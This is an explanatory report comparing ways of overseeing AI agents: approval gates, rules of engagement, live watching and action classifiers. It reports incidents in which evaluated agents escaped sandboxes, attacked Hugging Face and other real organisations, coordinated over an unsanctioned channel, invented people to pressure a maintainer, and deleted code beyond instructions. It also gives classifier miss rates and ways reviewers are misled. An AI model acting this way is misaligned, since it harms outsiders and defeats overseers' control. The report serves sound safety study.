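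In May 2026, six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They recommend that agents get human approval before any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Requests to delete logs should be quarantined until a person has reviewed them, presumably because a deleted log can't show what else the agent did.

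The agencies sort actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, much as AWS does. But they don't consider a few approval points sufficient. They also call for live monitoring, the ability to interrupt a task, and audits afterwards, and they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. Under that advice, a company should not give an agent a sensitive task just because a person will approve the last step.

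The European Union's AI Act is law rather than advice, but it specifies less about where approval belongs. Article 14 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which would probably exclude a coding agent that moves a company's customer records. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

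Article 14 specifically requires human approval only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement, migration, border and asylum uses. In other cases, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context, so a deployer could comply by requiring approval at a few points, monitoring the system live, or combining the two.

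None of this is binding yet, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The obligations for systems listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Harm between the gates

Critics of sparse approval can accept that every approval point works and still object that harm builds up between them. OpenAI favors sparse approval, but one of its examples supports this objection. An agent reads customer cases, some of them sensitive, and drafts replies that a person must approve before they go out. By the time the person reviews a reply, the agent has already read the cases, and it might disclose the same information through another route it is allowed to use.

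Small permitted actions can also add up. Suppose the invoice agent may make payments of up to $500 without approval. It could then pay out $50,000 in a hundred payments that nobody reviews. Jarmak describes the general problem as a sequence of individually permitted actions that together bypass a control.

The objection also applies to the approval gate itself. After an agent has worked for hours, a reviewer can't read everything it did and usually sees a summary. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a summary can hide where the decisive action occurred. The agent may also have written the summary, in which case it is making the case for approving its own work. Bengio and colleagues cite Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

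Supporters of sparse gates reply that this is an argument for placing gates better. OpenAI offers a measure for doing so, the "maximum completed effect", which is the worst outcome an agent can bring about before another independent decision. For the invoice agent, that figure is $50,000 or more, even though each payment is limited to $500. A cap on total spending since the last approval would lower it without requiring approval for each payment. The equivalent for the customer-case agent is to restrict which records it can read, or to put a gate before the sensitive ones.

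OpenAI also recommends testing permissions in combination, because access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages outside the company are far more dangerous together than apart. If designers miss a dangerous combination, being able to reverse the agent's work limits the damage. Bengio and colleagues report that Google Cloud has called for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them as one unit. An undo stack would help if an agent altered records, but not if it disclosed them.

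The problem of misleading summaries is also partly solvable. The scaffold can build the request from its own record of what the agent did, and automated monitors can examine the full run and send suspicious parts to a person. To find out what the monitors miss, Jarmak has people review a sample of unflagged cases, including the kinds where she expects the monitors to fail.

This reply is convincing for harms that designers can foresee and count, such as total spending, but weaker for harms from unforeseen combinations of tools. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even ignoring the order in which it uses them. Designers can test the pairs that look dangerous, but they can't test every sequence of tool calls possible in a long workflow.

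Monitors can cover some of the actions that people don't review, but they add requests for approval, and the design was attractive because it made few. Jarmak calculates that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. If each one goes to a person, approval requests are no longer rare. Having few human approval points is therefore safe only if accurate automated checks, narrow permissions and a way to reverse actions cover the work between them.

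Public documents rarely show whether deployers have these controls. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and governance sources about agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed how an agent's tools connect to other systems, and 37 clearly showed records of its activity. Only 6 clearly showed where checkpoints were placed, and only 2 how to recover from a wrong action. Developers may have better controls than they publish, but a customer with only the public documents usually can't tell where the checkpoints are.

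## The view that fixed limits and a live watch matter more, as in authorised red teaming

Clients who hire professional security testers to break into their systems set written limits before the test and keep someone on call who can stop it. They leave the steps in between to the testers and don't approve each break-in. People who want to supervise agents this way argue that approval gates only catch harms that someone anticipated when placing them. Fixed limits apply to the whole run, and a person watching may notice trouble that nobody predicted.

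### How a client supervises a security test

A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner orders to find its weaknesses. The owner's written permission separates it from a crime, which is why GTG-1002's operators told Claude they were authorised testers. The US standards agency NIST published a guide to such tests in 2008. Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* summarises the guide as emphasising planning, authorisation, rules of engagement, analysis of the findings and mitigation.

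Rules of engagement provide most of the supervision in authorised red teaming. According to The Art of Service's *PTES-PRE-2*, rules that follow the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, an established methodology, should cover permitted techniques, forbidden actions, time windows, people to contact, and the conditions under which testing must pause or stop.

The *Rules of Engagement Template* from RMA Security, a small testing firm, shows how specific fixed limits can be. Testers may move from machine to machine and prove that they could read data, but they may not take the data away. They also may not take services offline, delete production data, set up lasting access or touch systems outside the agreed scope. GTG-1002's agent would have broken two of these rules by copying records and setting up lasting access.

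During the test, the client has its own person in charge. Cobalt's *Red Team Rules of Engagement (RoE)*, a checklist from another testing firm, calls this person the "Trusted Agent". This is usually a senior member of the client's staff who can tell the testers' activity apart from a real attack. Under RMA's template, either side can halt the test at any time, and the testers must stop within 15 minutes and confirm in writing that they have stopped. Afterwards, the client analyses the findings and fixes the weaknesses.

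Suppose a hospital hires testers and allows them to attack its booking system but not its ventilators. If they find a way into the booking system at two in the morning, they go ahead without phoning anyone, because the hospital has already agreed to that. They phone only when they find something that the hospital could not have foreseen, such as signs that a real intruder got there first.

### A researcher at the screen for sixteen hours

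*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of agents working under this kind of supervision. In the Stanford-led experiment, ten professional testers and several agents looked for weaknesses in a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The team also built its own scaffold, ARTEMIS, and ran it for 16 hours in each of two configurations. In the ten hours that counted towards the ranking, the better configuration found nine valid weaknesses and outscored nine of the ten professionals.

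The team first listed the parts of the network that the agents could test. Everything else was out of scope, including outside vendors and cloud providers. The team also defined unsafe activity within the scope as making a service unavailable, permanently corrupting or deleting data, locking people out of their accounts, or trying to deceive staff.

A member of the research team then watched the agent live in every session. These watchers were computer science students with security experience, trained beforehand by the university's IT department. They had three independent ways to end a run in case one failed: kill the agent's process, shut down its machine or cut its network connection. Someone from the IT department also monitored the network during the sessions to see what was happening to the agent's target.

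GTG-1002's operators spent minutes reviewing hours of work, while the Stanford team spent at least an hour watching for every hour an agent ran. But the watchers did not approve individual steps. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025), a company post by one of the researchers, describes ARTEMIS as running "without human oversight". This can only mean that nobody directed it, since the team's paper describes constant observation.

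No agent left the scope or did anything unsafe, so nobody had to end a run for either reason. The experiment shows that a university can organise this kind of watch, but it did not test whether a watcher would recognise a dangerous action in time. ARTEMIS ran about three subagents at once on average, and up to eight, so the watchers had a lot to follow. The network's defences were also more lenient than usual, because the IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked.

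### What the guidance adds

Companies now sell penetration tests run by agents, and guidance for their customers combines the testers' traditional limits with approval gates. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026), an article from an industry nonprofit, calls for software-enforced limits: a list of destructive commands the agent can never run, a cap on how fast it works, and network filters that keep it in scope. It also calls for an emergency stop, a complete log that nobody can alter, and a person's approval for any action that is ambiguous, high-risk or "post-exploitation", meaning after a break-in.

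GTG-1002 put its clearest approval gate just before the break-in. The alliance also requires approval after the break-in, before the agent starts reading data or moving to other machines. That makes sense, because a client has usually agreed to the break-in already. The article is brief, has no named author and advertises a webinar, so it is better evidence of what the industry recommends than of what works.

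OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026) is a more formal document, though still an early draft (version 0.1.0). OWASP is a nonprofit foundation that publishes software security standards. The standard's first mandatory requirement is to specify and validate the rules of engagement. Of its 173 requirements, 26 concern enforcing the scope, 20 concern safety controls such as stop switches, and 19 concern human oversight, including approval gates.

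Astra, which sells security testing, explains that the standard calls for enforcing the scope while the agent runs, not just when someone configures it, and for enforcing safety limits outside the model. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, a survey by Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026), gives a good reason for this. A testing agent reads material from the systems it is attacking, so text planted there, like the text in the doctored invoice, could make the agent attack someone else.

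### Rules that the agent has only read

Ho's student project at Stanford tested what agents do when they receive rules of engagement as instructions. Four models each had half an hour with a simulated business website and half an hour with a simulated water-treatment plant. Ho counted how many of the known weaknesses each model found and scored safety separately. Availability is the share of automatic checks, one every 20 seconds, in which the service still worked. The other score falls as harmful events add up:

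risk management = 1 ÷ (1 + L)

Here L is a weighted total of events such as exposing personal records or putting the plant into an unsafe state.

Claude Haiku found 8 of the water plant's 10 weaknesses, but the plant passed only 17% of its checks. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of the website's 11 weaknesses and kept the site running throughout, but exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats. The other two models, from Google and Alibaba, caused no recorded harm, but neither found more than one weakness in either target.

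Ho stresses that this is a pilot, with eight runs and small models. The scoring is also rough, because runs with no recorded harm still got 0.69 for risk management instead of 1. But the website result shows a practical problem with relying on a live watch. A person checking only whether the site was up would have seen nothing wrong while the agent went through thousands of private records.

### When agents under test reached real systems

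In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents in their security evaluations had attacked outsiders. All three had removed some of the safeguards that ordinary customers get, to measure what the models could do. That left the test environment and the people watching it to prevent harm.

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got out through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that the sandboxes could reach. While looking for answers to their test tasks, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to work separately, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned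 channel between 7 and 13 July.

The live watch had failed before the isolation did. In late May, one internal team noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to this kind of evaluation. OpenAI says its on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". After an outage in early July, the company found that agents had taken over the internal service. It rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day. They compromised Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI stopped the evaluations only after an alert on 19 July.

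The June alert reached people two weeks before the breach. They had the power to stop the run, but they did not understand what they were seeing and apparently had no rule about when to stop. OpenAI has since written such a rule, and staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they weren't running on these evaluations. The company says the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident closely. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It is also adding two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work,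 tools to halt evaluations quickly, and clearer rules about who can stop or restart a run.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left its agents' internet access on, according to its *Incident Report*. It gave them no specific instruction against using that access on real targets or deceiving people. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of those ten runs, about one in five of the 43 it made.

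In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, so the project's own approval step blocked the code after AISI's controls had failed to.

AISI stopped every run within about an hour of its first alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because the evaluation had no monitoring of its own. AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way, since an agent may try something else if a task looks impossible.

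Anthropic searched its old records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 runs. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator meant that it did. Anthropic had set no limits on where Claude could look, and no one was monitoring the runs in real time. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

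| Evaluation | Limit on outside access | Who was watching | Time before discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARTEMIS | Written scope | A researcher and the target's IT staff, throughout | No breach seen |
| OpenAI | Isolation, which agents got around | Security staff responding to alerts | 11 days from renewed internet access to the decisive alert |
| AISI | None | General security monitoring | 3 days |
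| Anthropic | Isolation that was not in place | Nobody in real time | About seven months for the oldest case |

The table is only weak evidence for the Stanford design, because ARTEMIS used models from 2025 and only two of its runs lasted 16 hours. If about 8% of runs went wrong, as in AISI's evaluation, two runs would still both be clean 84% of the time. The three failures are stronger evidence. None of these evaluations had both a boundary that held and live monitoring of the agents, and approval gates would have helped only if someone had placed them on routes that nobody expected the agents to take.

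Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence. The company now asks outside evaluators for something close to rules of engagement for agents. They should seal the sandbox and verify the seal before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, and list the permitted targets and actions. A monitor given this scope should end the run if the agent goes outside it.

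Evaluators should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment. An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. If a description turns out to be wrong, as it did here, the agent may conclude that the real systems it finds are part of the exercise.

### The cost of watching

Having a person watch an agent constantly can cost more than the work being supervised. Lin and colleagues put the cheaper version of ARTEMIS at about $18 an hour and a professional tester at $60. If the watcher also cost $60 an hour, the supervised agent would cost $78, more than hiring the tester. If one person watched four runs, each would cost $33 an hour but get only a quarter of that person's attention.

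Having people watch every run live is impractical at the scale of a large AI company. If Anthropic's 141,006 runs had lasted half an hour each, watching them all would have taken about 70,500 hours, or 35 years of full-time work for one person. All three organisations are therefore moving to automated monitors that call a person when something looks wrong.

That saves money but takes time. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and they then have up to 30 minutes to decide whether a severe alert is false, so the decision could come an hour after the activity. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published harmful software on a public site, and the software had run on 15 real systems by the time the site removed it about an hour later. When harm spreads this fast, the monitor has to act before a person does. Anthropic has built a monitor for its internal evaluations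 that blocks the suspicious action, ends the task and then alerts someone.

Going without a live watch can also be expensive. After its incident, OpenAI paused some training, moved staff to security work and put its largest planned run of one type on hold, which it says brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A company could reasonably skip the live watch for an agent that sorts invoices and pay for one when an agent has the skill and opportunity to attack outsiders.

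### Harms that nobody listed

AISI, though a specialist AI laboratory, says it did not anticipate that agents with internet access would target real people. Professional testers' rules already covered this harm. Lin and colleagues had listed deceiving people as an unsafe activity the year before, and RMA's template allows simulated phishing only if the client has agreed to it. Critics of fixed limits can cite AISI's surprise as proof that no list of forbidden actions is ever complete, but borrowing the testers' rules would have helped.

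It also helps to list permitted systems instead of forbidden commands, because anything left off the list by mistake is then blocked rather than allowed. Such a list is easy enough to write for a penetration test with a defined target. It is harder for an agent that researches suppliers on the open web, because nobody can name every site it will need.

Even a perfect boundary does not prevent harm inside it. The water plant in Ho's test was in scope, and so were the personal records on the website. For such harm, the Cloud Security Alliance's mixture of limits and approval gates is more convincing than limits alone, because a person can still refuse a permitted action that is a bad idea in the circumstances.

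Boundaries can also have flaws that their designers don't know about, as OpenAI's did. The standard remedy is to use several boundaries. If, to take invented numbers, two boundaries each fail once in 20 attempts and fail independently, both will fail once in 400. But if they depend on the same internal service, a flaw in that service can defeat both, and the second adds very little protection. This is why OpenAI now stresses that its layers must be independent.

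In a penetration test, the party that could be harmed agrees to the test, helps write its limits and can stop it. Copying the testers' rules does not by itself give that party the same role. Hugging Face had not agreed to a test and had nobody to call. It detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

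## The view that every action should be checked, mostly by machine

An agent can do damage at any step of a long run, including steps where nobody thought to place an approval gate. The command that deleted PocketOS's production database went through no checkpoint. Some developers therefore want a check on every action. Since nobody can carefully read hundreds of commands a night, these developers leave most of the checking to a machine.

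The checker is usually an action classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each proposed action before it runs. Because it checks every action, designers don't have to predict which ones could do lasting damage, which might be only five of the 400 commands in a database migration. A classifier also avoids the fatigue that makes human reviewers less attentive over a long night.

### Reading every action by hand

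People can do this checking themselves. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. A careful engineer knows things that no classifier does. For example, she may remember that the finance team still uses a table the agent is about to delete, even if nobody mentioned it in the session.

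Anthropic concedes that switching to its own classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually reviews every action carefully. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

The drawback is that reviewing 400 commands at 30 seconds each takes three hours and 20 minutes, and the agent sits idle until each answer comes. Few people stay careful for that long. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did.

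Some users divide the checking between the classifier and themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who lets the classifier handle most of his sessions but verifies each step by hand on production systems. A manager at Garner Health configured the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Both examples come from a post about satisfied customers on Anthropic's product blog, so they don't show how common such caution is.

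### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced its classifier in March 2026 as part of "auto mode" in Claude Code. The company had been logging incidents in which its own agents went too far. One agent deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, and another attempted migrations on a production database. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, because the agent is trying to help but does more than the user would approve.

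A proposed action can pass through six steps:

1. **Permission rules.** Rules set by the user or the company come first. They can allow an action, deny it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule so broad that most commands would skip the classifier.
2. **Free actions.** The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, apart from a few protected locations. Anthropic's reasoning is that people can inspect project edits later through version control, which keeps the earlier versions.
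3. **Fast check.** Everything else goes to the classifier, which gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning. Its instructions are to err on the side of blocking.
4. **Slow check.** If the fast check flags the action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. **Block.** A blocked action doesn't run. The agent has to look for a safer route and has instructions not to work around the block.
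6. **Referral.** After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and a person decides.

In the migration, the agent could edit its own scripts freely, but the command to delete the old database would go to the classifier, which would check whether a message from the engineer authorises this deletion. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

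The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. This keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps text planted in a file or web page away from the classifier. Leaving this material out also removes useful information. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. But when Anthropic tried including the material, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions.

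A classifier isn't subject to fatigue as a human reviewer is, but it can lose an instruction. If the engineer writes "wait until I review before deploying", auto mode will block deployments only while that message remains in the conversation. In a long session, the software condenses older messages and may drop that one. Anthropic recommends a fixed "deny" rule for any restriction that must hold.

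Referring an action to a person also requires someone to be there. In March, Anthropic said that a run with no way to ask a person would end when it reached the limit on blocks. According to the September documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent now keeps working. An engineer who leaves such a run overnight can't count on repeated blocks to stop it.

### Why the slow check misses more

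Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slow check reviews only what the fast check has flagged, so all it can do is uphold a block or lift it. Lifting a mistaken block removes a false alarm, while lifting a correct one creates a miss. It can never catch anything that the fast check let through. The figures imply that it lifts about 95% of the mistaken blocks and 11% of the correct ones on overeager actions:

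final miss rate = 6.6% + (93.4% × 11%) ≈ 17%

Anthropic accepted the extra misses to make long runs practical. At the fast check's error rate, 400 ordinary actions would produce 34 mistaken blocks, well over the limit of twenty at which a person is called in. With both checks, the same actions would produce one or two.

The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it.

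The harm from a 17% miss rate depends on how often agents propose dangerous actions, which these tests did not measure. If an agent proposes one in a night, that action has a 17% chance of getting through. If it proposes five, and the classifier's errors are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one gets through. Gusto found a block in roughly 10% of its sessions, but that figure includes false alarms.

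### Outside testing and a new default

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later spent two weeks testing auto mode with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of all Apollo's attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

That total includes attacks that Apollo had already shown to Anthropic. A fairer test used a separate set that Anthropic never saw. On that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version's miss rate was 12% on this set too, the new rate would be about 8%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the rate doesn't apply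 to ordinary use.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference supports the classifier but is not conclusive, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the kind of work.

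On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and small-team plans. By December, Anthropic listed it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a popular code editor. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments, but the September documentation presents isolation as an optional extra layer.

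Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under the new default than under the old one. This is the main attraction for users who leave agents running overnight, but it also gives people fewer chances to notice an error that the classifier missed.

### Codex reviews what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and, by default, blocks network access. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review. When Codex asks to go beyond those limits, a second agent decides in place of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as changing the reviewer without granting Codex more permissions.

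*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. OpenAI estimates that, in general, Auto-review stops for a person about 200 times less often than manual approval.

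A model therefore reviewed only about 7% of the actions, while the sandbox's fixed limits covered the rest. Claude Code also allows reads and project edits without model review. In both products, "checking every action" means applying automatic rules to each action and having a model judge only those that the rules don't settle.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
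| What the reviewing model receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| When repeated blocks interrupt the agent | Three in a row, or twenty in a session | Three in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews |
| Overeager actions missed in the company's own test | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The Codex reviewer receives results, so it can check where a job number came from, but misleading text in those results can also reach it. The two miss rates don't show which design is better, because OpenAI tested invented cases, which may be easier to recognise, and Anthropic tested real ones.

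Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a security guarantee, since people and automated tests both found ways to mislead it. They also say it isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. For that they recommend additional safeguards, including monitoring the model's written reasoning.

### When the user's permission is unclear

The least favourable results come from tasks in which the user's goal is clear but the limits of the permission are not. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 such tasks in an artificial computing environment. In one type, a user asks the agent to cancel some old computing jobs that sit near similar jobs belonging to other people. Of the 253 actions the agent attempted that would change something, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised.

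Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0%, partly because it does not send every kind of action to the classifier. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did review, and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it reviewed. The share of tasks completed safely rose only from 29.7% when the same model ran without permission checks to 32.8% with auto mode.

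As Ji and colleagues stress, these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic measured accidental overreach in everyday work, whereas the stress test put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The stress test also used a single model, ran each task once and relied on an AI judge, which agreed with a human reviewer on 44 of 50 sampled actions. The 81% figure applies to a hard class of request, and the test doesn't measure how often real users make such requests.

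*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tasks with newer software and found that the problem persisted. The checkers missed 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code. These rates don't rank the checkers, because each one reviewed only its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's agent attempted 24 unauthorised actions while Codex's attempted 84. Codex's checker also wrongly blocked a smaller share of authorised actions, 10% compared with 37% for Claude Code's.

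The team then found that 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask for old files to be deleted, while the answer key allowed only the deletion of that user's own files. The test was therefore largely penalising the checkers for not knowing rules they had never been given.

When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and mistaken blocks also became rarer. Without the added sentence, a stronger checking model did not help, and Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. When the agents had the sentence from the start, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs.

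This suggests that classifiers work best alongside the written limits that professional security testers use. Before the migration starts, the engineer could write that the agent may delete only the old customer database, and only once the record counts match. But Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so each one was complete and correct. An engineer writing her own could easily forget the finance team's table.

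Auto mode and Auto-review do little to protect outsiders from a malicious operator, because both treat a user's explicit request as a reason to allow a risky action. Anthropic makes exceptions for some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, but users can still switch to another mode.

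## Whether the attackers' choices carry over to legitimate work

GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, let its agents work for hours but stopped them for human approval at a few points. Platform makers recommend similar points to ordinary companies. Both may have found the places where human judgement matters most, but the group was protecting its attack, while a company is also supposed to protect other people. We can see how far these aims overlap by asking, for each approval point, what would have happened if the operator had said no.

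### What a refusal would have saved

The first two columns below follow Anthropic's account of the campaign. The last two are inferences from the order of events.

| Gate | What the agent had already done | What a refusal would have saved the operator | What it would have saved the victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the target | Nothing | The effort and risk of the whole attack | Everything |
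| Approving the break-in | Mapped the target's systems, found a weakness and tested an attack | Hours of further work, and a conspicuous step that might fail | Nearly everything |
| Approving the use of credentials | Broken in, collected credentials and tried them on other systems | The risk of raising an alarm on a well-guarded system | The systems not yet opened |
| Approving which data to take | Copied the records, sorted them and created a lasting account | Storage, and time spent reading worthless files | Little or nothing |

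Of the three approvals that came after the agent had started work, the one before the break-in would have protected the victim best. In Anthropic's 14-step worked example, nine steps come before that approval, and the five after it include entering the network and exploring it from inside. A refusal would have prevented those five steps, but it would not have undone the testing, and the operator would still have had a written report of a working attack to use later.

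Anthropic describes the human approval of stolen credentials in two ways, and how much a refusal could have limited the attack depends on which is right. If people approved every use of stolen credentials to move through the network, a refusal would have confined the agent to the first machines. If they approved access only to the most sensitive systems, a refusal would have come after the agent was already inside the others.

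In the database example, the agent completes all nine of its steps before the approval, including the download and the creation of a lasting account. Anthropic says the download went to a "local system" but doesn't say whose. If that machine was inside the victim's network, a refusal might have kept the records from leaving. The attacker's account would have remained either way. An approval step meant to protect the victim would have had to come before the login, or at the latest before the extraction.

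The gates therefore become less useful to the victim as the attack proceeds, though all of them help the operator. A company that copied the last gate would let an agent export its customer database before asking a manager which records to keep, which would reduce clutter for the manager but come too late to protect the customers' privacy.

### Four explanations

Anthropic doesn't say why the operators chose these points. They may have distrusted the agent, feared exposure, needed someone's permission or had too little time to review more. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things as agents improve.

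Anthropic's account most directly supports the explanation that the attackers kept approval gates because they distrusted the agent's output. Anthropic calls Claude's overstated and invented findings "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". If distrust was the reason for the gates, they should disappear as agents become more accurate, starting where software can check the result. The gate on break-ins should go early because a break-in either works or fails. Human review of stolen data should last longer because it is harder to test whether a file is worth having.

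Several of the 2026 cases fit this. The criminal GTG-50020 had agents re-test each way into a system before reporting it. A French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic labels GTG-50029, had agents vet findings from different AI models. People still commonly reviewed what the agents had stolen.

But operators don't always require human approval for an unreliable agent. In July 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking actor who ran an autonomous agent alongside manual attacks. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the operator sent the agent one instruction and left it to run. The agent judged its first kind of target unpromising and picked another. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* reports that the agent's attempts failed, while the actor's manual attacks elsewhere had confirmed results.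 The operator apparently saw no need to check the agent's plans, probably because they lost so little when an attempt failed.

Attackers may require human approval before breaking into a network because they fear exposure. Breaking in is usually more conspicuous than looking at the network from outside. If so, better agents wouldn't remove the reason for approval. Spies who want to remain hidden for months would keep requiring it, while criminals who expect their victims to find out anyway would stop.

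The contrast between GTG-1002 and the criminals of 2026 looks like an example of this. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the tools in this case sacrifice stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) adds that the system could attack without seeking human approval once it had found a weakness. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates staged one victim's data on a public website to force a payment, so secrecy was no longer much use to them.

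GTG-1002's own behaviour fits this explanation less well. Its agents probed many organisations at once, at a pace no human could match, before anyone approved a break-in. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. If the group had placed its approval gates mainly to stay hidden, it would have had reason to put one before the probing too.

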